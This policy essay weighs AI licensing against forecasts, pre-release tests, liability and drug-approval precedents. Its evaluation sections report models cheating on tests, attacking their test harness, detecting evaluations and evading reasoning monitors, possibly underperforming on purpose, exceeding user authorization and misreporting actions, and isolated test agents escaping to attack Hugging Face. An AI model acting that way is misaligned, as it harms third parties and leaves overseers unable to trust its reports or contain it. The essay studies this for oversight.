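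*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, makes this point more generally. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how much better. The essay argues that a small gain in score may reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. For tasks such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success at all would be transformative, and further increases in the success rate would matter much less.

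Real conditions can make a model weaker than its score suggests. Naam reports that between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. In the Zero Energy test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

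Some dangers have no suitable test yet. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models on ordinary benchmarks, because nobody has written tests hard enough for them. Time horizons partly solve this by putting different tests on one scale. But people still have to write the harder tasks eventually, and a scale based on software work is of little use for forecasting capabilities related to biological weapons.

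An agency has to care about errors in both directions. If a forecast is too low, Heron arrives before the tests are ready and is stored in a data center built to keep out weaker attackers. If it is too high, developers pay for protection they don't need, and after several false alarms they and Congress may ignore a correct warning. Average error can fail to show either problem, because a forecast that is a year early for one model and a year late for the next averages to zero.

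### The record a legal trigger would need

Before giving a forecast of Heron's hacking skill legal effect, Congress would need to see earlier forecasts of hacking skill, made about as far ahead as the law requires, perhaps six to twelve months. The agency should have fixed the test, the pass mark and the testers' budget before it knew the result, and published its failed forecasts along with its successful ones. It should also have compared each forecast with a simple rule, such as continuing last year's trend, because officials have no reason to prefer a complicated method that is no more accurate.

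The record would have to be fairly long to show whether an agency's forecasts are reliable. An overconfident agency whose 90 percent ranges contain the outcome only 60 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of five forecasts right, and it would look competent. With 20 independent forecasts, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting at least 17 right. But 20 forecasts based on the same trend are not independent, because a change of pace makes them all wrong at once. A useful record would therefore cover several developers, more than one testing organization and at least one period in which the trend changed.

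None of the forecasts described here comes with such a record. Pimpale and colleagues' comparison of methods comes closest in design, but its tests of past accuracy did not include hacking, and some covered forecasts only two months ahead. Jones and colleagues made many forecasts and checked them carefully, but only for models that already existed.

Existing trends are probably good enough to justify bringing a test forward by three months, because a test needs less certainty than a refusal. To require expensive security on the basis of a forecast, officials would need a record of hacking predictions at the right lead time, and to refuse a license they would need a stronger record. If they had used AISI's February 2026 estimate to refuse Heron a license, its developer could have pointed to the November estimate, which expected the same danger more than a year later. By May, new models had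 exceeded both estimates.

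## What testing before release can and cannot show

If forecasts are too weak to justify refusing Heron a license, the board has to rely on tests of the finished model. Suppose testers ask Heron to break into a simulated hospital network and it never gets in. The board can conclude that Heron lacks the ability only if the testers made enough attempts, gave the model tools as good as an attacker's and tested the version that will go on sale. It also has to assume that Heron did not deliberately underperform.

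### What twenty failures prove

Suppose Heron fails all 20 attempts. If its true chance of success is p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Heron might therefore still succeed about 14 percent of the time. At that rate, a criminal who also made 20 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Testers would need 299 attempts, all failures, to bring that limit below 1 percent, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1 percent.

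These limits apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its horizon and always failed on others, so repeating one task reveals little about how it will do on another. The board would learn more about hospitals in general from 20 attempts on 20 different networks than from 20 on the same one.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Testers also have to bring out the most a model can do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers commonly say in their policies that they intend to run tests that do not underestimate a model's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's work on hacking shows that it is hard to know when testers have done enough.

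AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the control systems of an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

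AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model and reported that it finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough measurement. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six with 26 to 88 percent. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent on the first network, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A board that had tested only the earlier version would have had no evidence of that improvement, so a license has to specify which version it covers.

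More computing also helped, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attacker with more money could go past that limit, and so could a government tester. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 299 full-length attempts would cost about $300,000, far less than training a frontier model. It is harder for testers to allow for tools that don't exist yet. AISI runs its shorter hacking tasks with a simple set of tools, and says that better ones would raise the scores. Customers may build those better tools a month after Heron's release.

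In other ways the test was too easy. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Success in this test may therefore exaggerate the danger to a well-defended hospital. A failure may still understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

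### Three results for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

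| How METR scored cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None stated |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, though finding a way around the rules is also a skill, and in a hacking test it may be the one officials are worried about.

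Under the hypothetical 40-hour trigger from the earlier forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need a detailed review if scored by the first rule, but would need one if scored by either of the other two. A statute that used time horizons would therefore have to specify the scoring rule in advance. METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An agency in the same position would rely on a forecast and the developer's figures, both of which the test was supposed to check.

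The evaluation was also less independent than a government test could be. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to the review, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

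### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In the worst case, it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

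Checking a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. thezvi expects future versions to recognize every test unless OpenAI changes course. But a model can recognize a test and still perform at its full ability, so recognition alone does not prove that a score is too low.

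Awareness of being tested may make a model look worse than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes an OpenAI study of models that reason about how a test will score them. The models that reasoned this way more often were more reliable at obeying warnings in real work than in similar test cases. A licensing board therefore could not correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every reassuring result. It would need more realistic tests and records of how the model behaves in actual use.

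GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. METR thinks that if a later model misbehaved much less, an ordinary test before release could not show whether the model was safer or had learned to hide the same behavior. To find out, METR says, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Safeguards after release

A developer may concede that Heron can hack but argue that its safeguards will stop criminals from using it to do so. The board then has to test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a high refusal rate protects much less against a persistent attacker than it first appears to. If ten different tricks each had an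 independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would work about 59 percent of the time. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other defenses, including software that screens conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

A good result for one model also does not carry over to the next. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model had become easier to trick in some respects. The company adjusted their refusals before release, which it could do because it knew which tricks to test. People will invent other tricks once Heron is on sale, and officials may then have to act against a model that customers already use, as the US government did with Anthropic's model in June.

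### A trial with people in a laboratory

For biological weapons, a test score is even further removed from harm, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do this work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without the usual filters on dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff assessing the results did not know which group each person was in.

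Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show that the models did not help. The 95 percent interval for AI users' chance of success runs from about a quarter of the other group's chance to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, it would have needed about 600 people to have an 80 percent chance.

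Partial progress suggests that AI helped somewhat. A larger share of the AI users than of the others reached each of 21 steps, out of 22 that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of the AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. It still makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

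The result does not cover several more dangerous cases. Trained biologists might benefit more from a model than novices, who may not know enough to notice when its answer is wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people may connect them to laboratory equipment. But the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and these steps would stop many would-be attackers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

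A licensing board could not wait for a trial like this before each decision. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. But the board could use such trials to learn how much written biology tests overstate the help people get, and apply that knowledge to later models.

### Tests that changed a company's decisions

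Imperfect tests have still led OpenAI to delay or restrict its own products. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and experts' assessments. Under its rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

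Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a replacement from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the new benchmark than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break into a well-protected browser and take over an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

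OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It released the model in September but reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that a specialized version, GPT-6 Cyber, went only to vetted customers. The tests therefore changed how OpenAI released its models, much as the conditions on a license would.

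OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved a release planned for October because of the model's behavior. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had been trying to stop the model from giving up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A licensing test that measured only dangerous skills could have missed this problem.

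Supporters of licensing can cite these decisions as proof that tests are good enough to act on, and opponents can reply that the company acted without a license. Both have a point, but the decisions don't show what a less cautious company would do with the same results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. Nobody outside the company can know whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm, because few people used it.

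Two good testers can also disagree. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intend. But Mint reported that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. The tests used different situations, so both results may be right. A board that saw only one result would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model was safer.

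### Harm during the test

All of this assumes that the model does no damage before the board decides, but testing can itself cause damage. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents. Redwood Research, which investigated the resulting breach with METR (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

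OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release one of the models involved, a research prototype, so even the strictest release license would not have covered that model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

Twelve days before the test began, METR had published its findings on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI used in the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses the pursuit of high scores by unintended means as one of the incident's lessons. OpenAI also acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. METR's June evaluation had found a relevant weakness, but its measurement of that weakness did not show what would happen when a very large number of agents worked at once.

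According to the technical report, the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Testers often remove such safeguards to see everything a model can do, which makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. The same would be true in a government laboratory, so if Congress required officials to test Heron without safeguards, it would also have to require them to contain it.

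OpenAI strengthened its containment after July, but on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access. Mint reports that a monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

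Companies also use their best models internally long before selling them. The Indian Express reported that three of the unreleased models behind the faster research at Anthropic finished training between July and October. A board that first examined such a model just before its release would be months too late to prevent any harm the model could do inside the company.

Officials could make checks before release without requiring a license for training. They could verify that a test environment is isolated before the developer runs anything dangerous in it, and require a test before employees use a model widely. Outside experts could also work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors could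 notice a problem while there is still time to contain it, but they have no legal authority to stop a training run.

### Studies that would link tests to harm

None of these tests has a record of how well its results predicted harm. An agency could start by measuring how often testers miss an ability that is known to be present. Researchers would give 20 models a hacking skill that appears only when a password is entered, and mix them with 20 models that lack the skill. Testers would examine all 40 without knowing which were which. If they found 16 of the 20, their detection rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 56 to 94 percent. The share of the other 20 that they wrongly flagged would be their false alarm rate. The earlier calculations of when a veto is worthwhile used invented values for both rates because no measurements were available.

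A hidden skill that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in training, so the agency should also retest real models after release. It could record Heron's result in April and repeat the test in October with the best tools customers have built. If the score rose from 20 to 35 percent with no change to the model, officials would know that their safety margin should have been at least 15 percentage points. After retesting a dozen models, they could base the margin on the increases they had measured.

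To measure hacking skill, testers should have the same models attack both undefended networks and networks that staff and software are defending. AISI plans to add active defenses to its simulations. If the models ranked in the same order on both, the undefended test could serve as a rough guide to the defended one. Testers can also try models on real software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. That outside confirmation makes the flaws better evidence of skill than a benchmark score. They did no known harm, because Mozilla learned of them and began releasing fixes.

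For biology, researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, about 600 people and a third group thoroughly trained in using AI. They should give the models the usual written tests at the same time. If large gains on those tests came with small gains in the laboratory, officials could stop treating a high written score as nearly equivalent to dangerous ability. If the two rose together, officials would have a much better reason to refuse a release based on the written tests.

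The hardest study to carry out would compare models' scores before release with attacks that use them afterwards. Companies hold back the models that look most dangerous, so researchers rarely see what those models would have done. Pairs of similar models released under different restrictions could help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If two such models had equally many users but only one had strict identity checks, a difference in attacks would be evidence of the checks' effect, while few attacks with either model would suggest that the benchmarks exaggerate the danger. Researchers would need the companies' records of blocked attempts as well as reports from victims, who often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

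## What acting too early and acting too late would cost

A stricter pass mark for tests like Heron's usually prevents some false approvals but increases false refusals. Whether a review is worth having depends on how often it produces each error and how much harm each error does.

### One calculation with two errors

The figures in this example are invented. A new model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm if released. A review catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 5 percent of the safe ones. The delay from each review costs $50 million, and each wrongful refusal costs the public $1 billion.

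harm avoided = 0.002 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $100 million

cost = $50 million + 0.998 × 0.05 × $1 billion ≈ $100 million

The review roughly breaks even, so a modest change in any one figure decides whether it is worthwhile.

| Figure | Starting value | A change that favors review | A change that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.2% | 0.4%: gain of $100 million | 0.1%: loss of $50 million |
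| Harm from a dangerous model | $100 billion | $200 billion: gain of $100 million | $50 billion: loss of $50 million |
| Dangerous models caught | 50% | 80%: gain of $60 million | 25%: loss of $50 million |
| Safe models wrongly stopped | 5% | 1%: gain of $40 million | 10%: loss of $50 million |
| Cost of delay per review | $50 million | $10 million: gain of $40 million | $100 million: loss of $50 million |
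| Cost of a wrongful refusal | $1 billion | $500 million: gain of $25 million | $2 billion: loss of $50 million |

Supporters of licensing mostly argue that the harm could be far above $100 billion. At $10 million per life, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, and an epidemic could kill many more. Supporters of testing without a veto expect officials to catch fewer dangerous models and wrongly stop more safe ones. Critics of licensing expect larger losses from delay and refusal, and many also think a refusal prevents only part of the harm because a similar model will soon appear elsewhere. If a refusal prevented a quarter of the harm, the review would avoid $25 million of harm and still lose $75 million overall.

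With the starting figures, about 50 of every 51 models the review stopped would be safe. Refusing them could still be right, because a failed test raises the chance of danger from 0.2 to about 2 percent. A 2 percent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of about $2 billion, which is more than the $1 billion lost by a refusal. But an agency whose refusals were nearly all mistaken in hindsight would have trouble keeping public support.

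The middle position, in which testers only report their results, depends on how well developers can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose, with the same figures, that developers know their products well enough to hold back 80 percent of the dangerous models that fail but only 20 percent of the safe ones. Reporting then avoids $80 million of harm per model and costs $60 million, so it does better than a veto. If developers do no better than chance and hold back half of each, it avoids $50 million and costs $75 million.

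The calculation holds the chance of danger constant, but the prospect of a review may lower it by giving a developer a reason to fix its model beforehand, and competition may raise it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a model by three economists, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, of a race to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. As more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. Firms may keep racing when they expect a bad outcome, since a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. The model is theoretical and gives no figure for the table.

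### How much evidence an approval needs

The costs of the two errors also determine how much testing officials should demand. In the example, a wrongful approval costs 100 times as much as a wrongful refusal, so officials should approve a model once the odds of danger are below about 1 to 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how many tests without a harmful result would bring the odds down by a given factor:

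tests needed = −ln(factor) / (p × (1 − r))

Here p is the share of tests in which a dangerous model does something harmful, and r is an acceptable model's rate divided by p. A model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous starts at odds of about 1 to 19, which must fall to 0.19 times that value, or about 1 to 100. If p is 1 percent and r is one half, about 330 tests without harm are enough. If p is instead 1 in 100,000, officials need about 330,000.

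Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. More skillful testing can help more than extra questions. Suppose a team of experts can make 90 percent of dangerous models do something harmful, but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails with Heron, the odds that Heron is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, so a single attempt would be enough here. A team that succeeded with 90 percent of both kinds would look equally skilled, but its failure would leave the odds unchanged.

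### Whom a delay holds back

Refusing to license a model prevents less harm if attackers can get a similar ability elsewhere, and it does damage if defenders cannot. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem for developers deciding whether to publish a model's parameters. Its baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute. These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it, because the times are assumed.

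Immediate release would give the model's capabilities to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, because more of those attackers would have them anyway. But it would also help opportunistic criminals, most of whom have no other way to get such a model. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. How often each policy is best depends strongly on the range of values tested.

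Giving selected defenders a head start works only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before everyone else gets the model. With Commey's figure for attackers and a general release after six months, defenders who need three months on average have about a 74 percent chance of being ready in time. Defenders who need a year on average have a 32 percent chance, and doubling the head start to a year raises that only to 44 percent. In this example, helping defenders work faster improves their chances more than delaying the general release further.

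### The value of waiting

A developer who leaves a wild valley alone now can build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that when people may learn more later, they should be more cautious about irreversible steps than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. Economists call the value of what people learn by postponing such a step quasi-option value, according to the OECD.

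Suppose Heron's developer wants to publish the model's parameters. If Heron is harmless, publication would bring $2 billion in benefits. But there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication would do $10 billion of net harm. A six-month study would determine whether Heron is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits of a harmless model by $200 million.

publish now: 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion = $0.8 billion

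study first: 0.9 × $1.8 billion = $1.62 billion

Publishing immediately has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth twice as much. If the developer sold access through an API instead, it could withdraw a dangerous Heron after six months, when the model had done perhaps $1 billion of harm. Selling now would then be worth $1.7 billion (0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $1 billion), slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also pointless if nobody uses the time to learn anything. The case for delay is therefore strongest when nobody could withdraw the model after release and a short study could detect the danger.

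The same reasoning can favor postponing a rule because, as the OECD notes, policy costs may be irreversible too. If Congress makes companies build secure testing facilities and the danger turns out to be small, the companies can't recover the money. A start-up that closed because of a licensing law will not reopen when Congress repeals it. Legislators who wait a year might learn from incident reports which models need a license, but during that year a developer could publish a dangerous model. Legislators have to compare the permanent losses that acting and waiting could each cause. A temporary or narrow rule does less harm if it proves mistaken.

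A delay can also stop people from learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects become visible only with time, while others appear only when people use a technology more widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because continued progress had taught people a lot without causing significant harm. They wrote this in early June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

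Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit on how far a company may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the limit and may not exceed it. They prove that, in their model, this gives the public the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned privately or exactly how much risk it is willing to take. A company that stays below the limit usually does so because it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open, and the public also benefits from that caution. They assume that the regulator can enforce the limit, and they do not show where to set it. For Heron, the regulator would approve sales to 100 customers, then 10,000, with each step depending on what it learned from the last.

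*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early research pause with a later one of the same length. The early pause protects people from more of the models that follow. The later one may produce better research, because scientists can use stronger models, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But the public is less protected in the meantime, and the pause may be more dangerous if companies already have powerful models. If research is equally productive at any time and its results last, the early pause is better.

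### Shavell's four conditions

Prior approval also has to be better than making developers pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether regulation or liability controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

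Liability works better when the company knows more than the government, because the company can choose the cheapest effective precaution. Heron's developer knows more about the model's training and behavior than any official does. The government may know more about foreign hackers and biological weapons, and it can compare several companies' models. This is a reason to rely on liability for ordinary defects and to give officials a stronger role where judging the danger requires secret intelligence.

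Whether the company could pay depends on its size. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic plans to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, so on paper it could pay for $100 billion of harm, but its shares might lose much of their value after such a disaster. A start-up worth $5 billion could cover only a twentieth of the damage. This condition therefore favors prior regulation for catastrophes, and for small developers it also favors it for much smaller harms, so a rule that exempts small companies leaves out the ones for which liability works worst.

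A company also has less reason to be careful if it expects to escape a lawsuit. Suppose criminals use Heron to do $100 million of damage, but victims have only a one-in-five chance of tracing the attack to Heron. The developer expects to pay $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million preventing the attack. This is an argument for regulating misuse that is hard to trace, but it is weaker where a company keeps good records and must report what its models do.

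A liability system costs little to run until somebody is hurt, while a licensing agency must pay to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small. Even ten times that budget would be modest next to the $1.2 billion a year that delaying 24 models costs in the invented example. It could be affordable to review a few frontier models, but not every product built on them.

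Shavell's conditions support regulation most clearly where a harm is very large or hard to trace. In a second article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argues that combining regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. A license could set minimum precautions for Heron, and liability would give its developer a reason to do more.

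### What drug approval has cost

Advocates of AI licensing often compare it to drug approval. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that AI laboratories, like drug laboratories, should keep developing new products while somebody checks each one before general release. Economists have measured the effects of drug approval for decades, and their results depend on which part of the system they examine.

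Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the 1962 law that made American companies prove a drug's effectiveness. The number of new drugs with an active ingredient not sold before fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 in 1963–1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

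Comparing two periods cannot by itself show that the law caused the whole decline, because companies might have been running out of easy discoveries. Officials also resisted such calculations. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website calls the policy community's reception of attempts to evaluate drug regulation "exceedingly chilly". The larger limitation for AI is that Peltzman weighed missed cures against money wasted on ineffective drugs. His comparison is a fair warning against making Heron's developer prove the model useful, but it is little help in judging a review that looks only for catastrophic dangers.

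From 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts made drug companies pay fees in return for quicker approval decisions. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and attributed about two thirds of the fall to the laws. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years from earlier access and lost at most about 56,000 to unsafe drugs.

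The advantage is less certain when measured in money. Philipson and Sun report a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest gain only just exceeds the highest cost. The life-year estimate of harm counts only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, so it omits any harm from drugs that stayed on sale. These results support paying for faster review, not abolishing it. An AI agency that cut its delays in the same way would reduce one of the main harms in the two-error calculation.

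The right balance also varies between diseases. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how much risk of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept to minimize total expected harm. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. The earlier working paper put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 27.9 percent, because patients had no good treatment and little to lose, but found 2.5 percent too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. Using one pass mark for every AI danger would repeat the mistake of using one limit for every disease. Officials could tolerate more doubt about a model that might help with petty fraud than about one that might help start an epidemic.

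Officials may still be too strict if they worry about their own reputations. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers write about people killed by an approved drug, while those who die waiting for a drug go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". AI could reverse part of this pattern, because a company whose model officials refused would complain loudly, while victims of a cyberattack might never discover which model the criminals used.

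### Where the comparisons fail

Evidence from a drug trial remains useful after approval because the drug's molecule stays the same for years, but Heron's developer may change the model every month. Drug trials also measure effects on the patients who take the drug, whereas people harmed by Heron may never have used it.

Delay also takes up more of an AI model's commercial life than of a drug's. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If Heron leads the market for six months, a 30-day delay uses up about 16 percent of that time. The same delay would use up less than 1 percent of a drug's ten years on the market.

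The paperwork needed to question AI companies could take longer than a model stays in the lead. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains that American agencies normally need White House approval to send a standard set of questions to ten or more companies, and that the approval process has two stages of 60 days each. An agency might have to repeat the process whenever new model designs or safety tests changed its questions. At METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon of the best models would more than double in those 120 days. The article recommends that Congress grant an exception to the approval requirement.

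Nuclear power shows how hard it is to measure the time that licensing adds to a project. The company that planned two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 2008 and received its licenses in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023. Most of those 15 years went into construction, but licensing may have added more than the four-year review, because safety rules also affect how builders work and what they have to redo. The benefit is even harder to measure, because serious reactor accidents are rare with or without a particular rule.

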